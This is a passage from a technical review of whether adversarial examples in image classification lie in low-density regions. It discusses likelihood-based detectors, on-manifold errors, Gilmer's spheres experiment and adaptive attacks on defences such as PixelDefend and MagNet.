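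Fetaya and colleagues' models illustrate the trade-off between likelihood and accuracy. A model trained only for likelihood achieved 3.47 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and classified 56.8% of images correctly. Adding a classification term to the training loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but made the likelihood slightly worse, at 3.54 bits per dimension.

Even a very confident classifier needs only a small difference in likelihood. To give the correct label a probability of 99.999%, it is enough for its log-likelihood to exceed each alternative by

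ln 10 + ln(0.99999/0.00001) ≈ 13.8 nats

A photograph of a horse with the label "ship" is then only about 14 nats less likely than the same photograph with the right label. This difference is tiny compared with the normal variation in likelihood between photographs, so the mislabelled pair isn't an outlier under the model.

A change of label therefore changes the log-density by a few nats, whereas a perturbation with a budget of 8 lowered it by thousands in the simplified Gaussian calculation. Nearly all of that drop must come from the perturbation's texture. A drop in likelihood may therefore show only that the image contains added noise, whether or not the noise fools a classifier. A perturbation that changed the label without making the pixels less predictable might hardly lower the likelihood.

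### Comparing an attacked image with its own original

One can reply that the house-number result compares images of different subjects, while Song and colleagues measured the same test images before and after perturbing them. The subject, background and amount of natural detail are therefore the same in both sets. If the likelihood falls, the perturbation must have caused it, and the difference in smoothness between images of house numbers and images of horses doesn't affect the comparison.

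This is a good reply to the claim that the measured fall is an artefact of image complexity, and it largely answers the objection about coordinates. A smooth change of coordinates can change how different photographs rank, but it hardly affects a comparison between two nearly identical ones. Suppose the original values in the earlier Gaussian calculation are all near 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, and we square every value before computing the density. The factor from the change of coordinates is then almost the same before and after the attack, and the fall of about 3,780 nats shrinks by only about 6.

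But the attacked image may still be likelier than many unaltered photographs, so the comparison doesn't show that it is improbable among natural images. A detector normally has no access to the clean original, so it has to compare the image with other photographs, and differences in subject and detail again affect the likelihoods.

Comparing versions of the same photograph also doesn't distinguish adversarial perturbations from random noise, which lowered the likelihood in Song and colleagues' experiment but was mostly harmless. The comparison supports the claim that common attacks move images towards lower density, but not the claim that low density causes the misclassification.

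### Repairs to the likelihood test

Since 2018, researchers have proposed several ways to correct the likelihood. A typicality test rejects images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick and others proposed it in 2019, and *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies it to single images with the score

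|−log p(x) − H|

In practice, H is usually the average negative log-likelihood of the training images.

A likelihood ratio compares an image's likelihood under two models. Ren and others trained a second model on randomly altered images, so that it would learn mainly background statistics, and subtracted its log-likelihood from the first model's. Changing the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. To correct for image complexity, Serrà and others compared the likelihood with the image's compressed size instead of a second model's likelihood.

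*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* addresses the volume problem by using the intrinsic dimension around each image. An image may have a high density but lie in a region with so few directions of variation that the region contains almost no probability. Combining density with local dimension can identify such images. However, Bomatter and colleagues report that estimating the local dimension takes too much computation to be practical for modern flows, because it requires the derivative of every output with respect to every input.

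They compared several of the other repairs with their own method, which doesn't use likelihood. It uses a flow to convert an image into noise, then checks whether the resulting numbers look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The table shows how often each method rated a randomly chosen foreign image as more unusual than a randomly chosen image of the kind used in training.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | Noise test |
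|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 11% | 79% | 78% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 50% | 42% | 62% | 67% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 95% | 73% | 99% |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 73% | 69% | 22% | 91% |
| Faces | House numbers | 18% | 66% | 8% | 99% |

Typicality and the complexity correction greatly improve results on the original failure case, but each does worse than plain likelihood on some other dataset pairs. The noise test is more reliable, though it is not much better than guessing on faces when the model was trained on CIFAR-10. It also wrongly flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds.

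Likelihood ratios are also inconsistent. In Kim and Yoon's tests, one ratio scored 85% for house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model but only 18% for CIFAR-10 images under a model of faces. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that brightness alone could decide the result. When they raised the brightness of face images from 0.2 to 1.8 times the original, one ratio method's score under a CIFAR-10 model rose from 1% to 87%.

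Kim and Yoon's own fix, which adds more noise to images that look less like the training data, scored between 92% and 100% on ten pairs of datasets. But the similarity measure that sets the amount of noise did about as well without a density model. That measure uses features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, so most of the success probably comes from those features. Kim and Yoon don't claim that their method outperforms the similarity measure on these datasets.

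Better density models may not solve the problem either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) constructs an example in which the less accurate a model is made, the better it detects foreign data. It also reports that a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, can fail catastrophically at detection, and concludes that generative models are "not a principled solution". *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the standard fixes for still basing each decision on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood.

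These comparisons use images from other datasets and images with ordinary corruption, not adversarial examples, and a fix that works on those images may not work on adversarial ones. On images with added Gaussian noise, Bomatter and colleagues' test scored 91%, while plain likelihood scored 100%. A typicality test could even make an attacked image harder to detect. Suppose clean images average 3.4 bits per dimension and a very smooth one has 2.4. An attack that adds 1 bit per dimension brings the smooth image to the average, so the test rates the attacked version as normal and the clean original as suspicious.

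## Adversarial examples that are not improbable

A better density model would fix the problems with likelihood only if adversarial examples really are less probable than ordinary images. Song and colleagues measured low likelihoods for examples produced by attacks that searched for a wrong label without regard to density. Low density could be a necessary property of adversarial examples or a by-product of that kind of search.

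### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset whose density they knew exactly. Each data point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so all points on a sphere have the same density, and low density can't explain why the classifier would mislabel one of them.

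A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search restricted to the spheres still found errors. The nearest error it found from a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, and the outer sphere is 0.3 away.

Errors can be this rare and this close because the space has so many dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, any single coordinate is typically only about 0.045 from zero, so nearly all points are close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. Suppose all the errors lie in a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere. In three dimensions, the cap would start at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator would be about 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, the cap starts at a height of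 about 0.10, and a point on the equator is only about 0.10 away from it.

A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the average point. Gilmer and colleagues use this fact to derive an approximate upper limit that holds for any classifier:

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here μ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability μ. With n = 500, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 in 100 and only 0.21 for 1 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit. They add that most errors on the spheres are a small step from some correctly labelled point, so an adversarial example has no property that shows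 it was produced by tampering.

These errors can be avoided. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could check for errors exactly. With unlimited training data, it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but the ellipsoid cut through one of the spheres along 325 of its 500 axes. The error rate was still low because the mistakes along different axes cancel out for a typical point.

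Two other papers from the same year also suggest that the network is part of the cause. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an idealised model with the right symmetry built in (here, that rotating a point doesn't change its class) can have adversarial examples only in low-density regions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a method that gives a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data, even under attack.

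The spheres disprove the general claim that adversarial examples must have low density. They are much weaker evidence about images, as Gilmer and colleagues found when they tried the same reasoning on MNIST. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. But they could construct an error region that contained 1% of digits and was 6.59 away on average, so the geometry of the digits doesn't force errors to be close.

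Unlike the spheres, digits vary far more in some directions than in others. The distant region lies at the far end of a direction in which digits vary a lot. Gilmer and colleagues constructed another region at the far end of a direction in which digits hardly vary. It contained only 0.01% of digits, but the average distance to it was 0.084. An error region like this is rare but very close to ordinary images, which is roughly what one would expect from Tanay and Griffin's account of low-variance directions.

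### An almost perfect density model that accepts its own mistakes

Fetaya and colleagues object that the spheres example doesn't show whether a density model could detect such errors. An attack along a sphere leaves the true density unchanged, but a trained model only approximates that density. If the model assigns the attacked point a low likelihood under the correct class without assigning it a higher one under the other class, its total likelihood falls and a detector can reject it.

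Their other objection is that the two classes on the spheres never overlap. A model that gives the wrong class any density at a point on a sphere therefore assigns probability to something that never happens, which makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between model and data infinite in one of its two directions. A model that makes mistakes on the spheres is very bad by this standard, so its failure doesn't show whether a good density model would be safe.

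Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which a density model can be arbitrarily accurate, as measured by the divergence in both directions, and still fail. The table gives an example with illustrative numbers. It uses 500 dimensions, perturbations of length up to 0.1, and points spread evenly within each region.

| Distance from the centre | Class A | Class B | The model's version of class A |
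|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 to 1.1 | nearly all | none | nearly all |
| 2 to 3 | none | nearly all | none |

The model matches the distribution of class B exactly. It treats class A as uniform over a single ball of radius 1.1, which is almost right because nearly all the volume of a 500-dimensional ball is in its outermost layer. The model's only error is that it underestimates how many class A points lie in the inner ball. The divergence between the model and the true distribution is below 0.005 nats in both directions.

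Moving a class A point from the layer between 1 and 1.1 into the inner ball shifts it by at most 0.1. Class A is truly 100 times as likely as class B there, so the correct label is still A. Under the model, however, class B is about 5 × 10¹⁴ times as likely as class A. An attacker can cause this extremely confident mistake for nearly half of all data points.

The attack raises the density at the point by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁴ under the model and about 5 × 10¹⁶ under the true distribution. A detector that rejects improbable points would accept all of these attacked points.

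However, such a detector flags only low-density inputs. In this example, the inner ball is denser than anywhere else and contains only about 1 in 20,000 clean points. A test that also rejected unusually high densities, such as the typicality test, could reject the whole ball while rejecting very few clean points. The construction shows that a small divergence can't guarantee that a detector of improbable inputs will work, but not that real images are arranged like this. Fetaya and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the models or the data.

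### Errors along the image manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for misclassified images that were not improbable. Their main test used FONTS, a synthetic dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they had generated the images themselves, they knew the data manifold exactly.

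Ordinary attacks, with a large budget of about 77 brightness levels, moved letters off this manifold. For almost every attacked letter, the closest point on the manifold was the original letter, so the perturbation left the manifold nearly at right angles. The result was the same on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, where the manifold had to be estimated from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. The FONTS result is unusually direct evidence for the off-manifold claim because it doesn't depend on a trained density model, but it doesn't distinguish attacks from random noise.

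Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors on the manifold. They call an altered image x̃ an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier f gives it a wrong label although the original label y is still the most probable one under the true distribution:

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

The second condition excludes images that have really turned into something else, such as a 5 redrawn until it is a 6.

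On FONTS, such errors were ordinary letters in a slightly different position, size or slant. FONTS draws these settings uniformly from fixed ranges, so a misclassified letter within the ranges is as likely to occur as any other. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and photographs of celebrities, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold with a separate generative model for each class. The resulting errors included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar, whereas ordinary attacks produced noise-like patterns.

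On-manifold adversarial examples behave like generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new images. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced test errors, especially on FONTS when there were few training images.

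This makes sense if an on-manifold adversarial example is just an image that could have been in the test set and that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker finds it deliberately rather than by chance. More training images cover the manifold more densely and remove some of these mistakes. But even a large number of training images adds almost no coverage off the manifold, which would explain why they gave no protection against ordinary attacks. The density explanation may therefore be right about the attacks it was meant to explain without covering every adversarial example.

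Whether on-manifold errors count as adversarial examples depends partly on the definition. Meng and Chen's definition excludes them because they are natural images. The plainer definition includes them if the change is slight, but a change such as a missing tail or collar is often easy to see. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples, which usually needed smaller pixel changes. Shamir and colleagues' measurements of on-manifold attacks are consistent with this.

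The evidence gets weaker as the images get more complex. A generative model can produce images slightly off the true manifold, and a classifier might then be reacting to the generator's flaws. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated letters were irregular and most of their generated faces were not very realistic. On Fashion-MNIST, the link between on-manifold errors and test error was also less clear, which they attribute to the generative models. FONTS avoids this problem, but it contains only synthetic letters.

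### Attackers who know the defence

If low density were unavoidable, defences based on it should survive an attacker who knows about them. Most of the ones tested did not.

MagNet's accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker knew the parameters of both its auto-encoders and the classifier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend without adversarial training to 9% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Song and colleagues had measured 46% against attackers who didn't know about the defence. A defence that replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from an image generator kept 55% accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues put the accuracy of its basic principle at 0% and attribute the rest to imperfections that hinder the attack. If they are right about the principle, the generator can produce digits that the classifier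 misclassifies.

These three defences were not unusually weak. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one conference in 2018 and found that seven had looked strong largely because they deprived attackers of useful gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD, which uses no model of natural images, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 8.

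A purifier's failure is only indirect evidence about density. PixelDefend may have made the attacked images more probable, as intended, and the classifier may still have mislabelled the purified images. Likelihood-based detectors provide a better test, because an attack on them succeeds only if the image gets a wrong label and a likelihood high enough to pass.

Fetaya and colleagues ran this test on their versions of Glow, using the Carlini-Wagner attack and the boundary attack, which doesn't need gradients. The table shows how often the attack produced an image that was both mislabelled and accepted by the detector. The ranges cover two versions of the model.

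| Dataset | Attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker also targets the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector rejected about 21% of clean test images but still accepted every image from the informed boundary attack. The perturbations were also tiny, with a length of at most 0.13, which is about 0.6 of a brightness level per colour value if spread evenly.

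Both attacks on CIFAR-10 had to stay within this distance, and both nearly always found a wrong label for at least one version of the model. Neither attack targeted the detector, but the model almost always rated one attack's images as improbable and mostly accepted the other's. Whether an adversarial example has low likelihood under this model therefore depends on which example the attack finds. The accepted images may still be improbable under the true distribution, since the model also accepted every blend of two photographs.

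The 0% on MNIST understates the model's vulnerability. The boundary attack had already found undetected mistakes within the allowed distance for 36–43% of digits when it ignored the detector, so the version that took the detector into account failed to find mistakes that exist. Fetaya and colleagues suggest that the results differ between the datasets because of images that lie between two classes, which the model rejects on MNIST and accepts on CIFAR-10.

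Diffusion purification differs in that part of its protection is mathematical. The limit given earlier on how much a perturbation can change any label's probability also holds for an informed attacker, as long as the attacker can't predict the random noise.

At a budget of 8, that limit guarantees almost nothing, so any protection has to come from how well the diffusion model works in practice. That is hard to test because diffusion purification usually involves both randomness and long chains of network evaluations, and Athalye and colleagues found that each can make a defence look stronger than it is.

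### Manipulating the reconstruction error

An attacker can also target the reconstruction error itself. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors of AI-generated images. Many image generators contain an auto-encoder, which tends to reproduce the generator's own images more accurately than it does photographs. These detectors therefore classify an image as generated if its reconstruction error is low.

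Demchenko and colleagues altered 300 pictures from three image generators by at most 1 to 10 brightness levels and compared them with 100 photographs. The alterations raised the reconstruction error enough for generated pictures to pass as real, and made all three tested detectors much less reliable. Pictures altered to fool a detector using one auto-encoder also fooled detectors using another, and the alterations still worked after ordinary compression and blurring.

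This partly supports the density explanation. Demchenko and colleagues expect the most damaging changes to lead off the manifold, where the auto-encoder can't reproduce the image well, and the higher errors fit that. But their attacker wanted a high error. Someone trying to get past MagNet's detectors needs both a low error and a wrong label, which is a different and probably harder task. Bouman and Heskes' low-error images don't settle this, because they were not small alterations of clean ones. The 2026 results do show that an invisible change to an image may change the error a lot, so the error is not a stable property of what the picture shows.

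### Does avoiding detection cost the attacker anything?

Defenders can reply that a detector is still useful if evading it requires larger changes or makes attacks fool the classifier less often. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this when they attacked their generative classifiers and detectors together. The detectors caught fewer attacks, but the classifiers also labelled more of the attacked images correctly.

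Li and colleagues also noticed that many of the successful Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST produced digits that looked ambiguous to people, somewhere between the original digit and the new one. If a 4 has to look partly like a 9 before the classifier calls it a 9, the attack has come close to changing the correct answer. These results come from digits and from a two-class task with airplanes and frogs. Fetaya and colleagues got similar results with the Carlini-Wagner attack but point out that Li and colleagues never tried the boundary attack.

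Other results suggest that attacks can evade these defences without larger perturbations. Athalye and colleagues kept to the perturbation sizes that each defence was claimed to withstand, and still reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. Against Fetaya and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, the boundary attack did better when it also targeted the detector, and its perturbations stayed within the same small distance.

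Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions, though neither is about adversarial examples in the usual sense. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) studies robots that predict the near future from a camera image before they act. Small changes to the image badly distorted the predictions. A detector built from the prediction model's own denoiser perfectly separated distorted predictions from normal ones in the paper's tests. In tests on four tasks, an attacker who also tried to evade the detector could do so only by giving up the distortion.

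In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images until people could hardly recognise them, but the classifier still gave them the original, correct label with almost complete confidence. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence caught none of these images. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between features caught all of them, but an informed attacker evaded it with no loss of success.

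The difference may come from what counts as success. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the predicted future differs greatly from the normal one, and their detector responds to predictions that look abnormal. These two measures are closely related, so reducing the detector's response tends to weaken the attack. When they tried to steer the prediction towards another realistic scene, which need not look abnormal, the decoded pictures still showed the original scene. Borji's attack only requires the label to stay the same, and the perturbation has a minimum size but no maximum. An enormous number of images meet these conditions, so it isn't surprising that some of them have ordinary features.

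An ordinary adversarial example lies somewhere in between. A wrong label and a low density are separate properties, unlike the two quantities in the robot experiments, but the attacker can change the input only slightly. Li and colleagues expected evasion to be harder when one model supplies both the label and the density, because a separate density model may overlook the features that the classifier relies on. Fetaya and colleagues' models also supplied both, but that didn't help on CIFAR-10, where the models had learned too little about what separates the classes.
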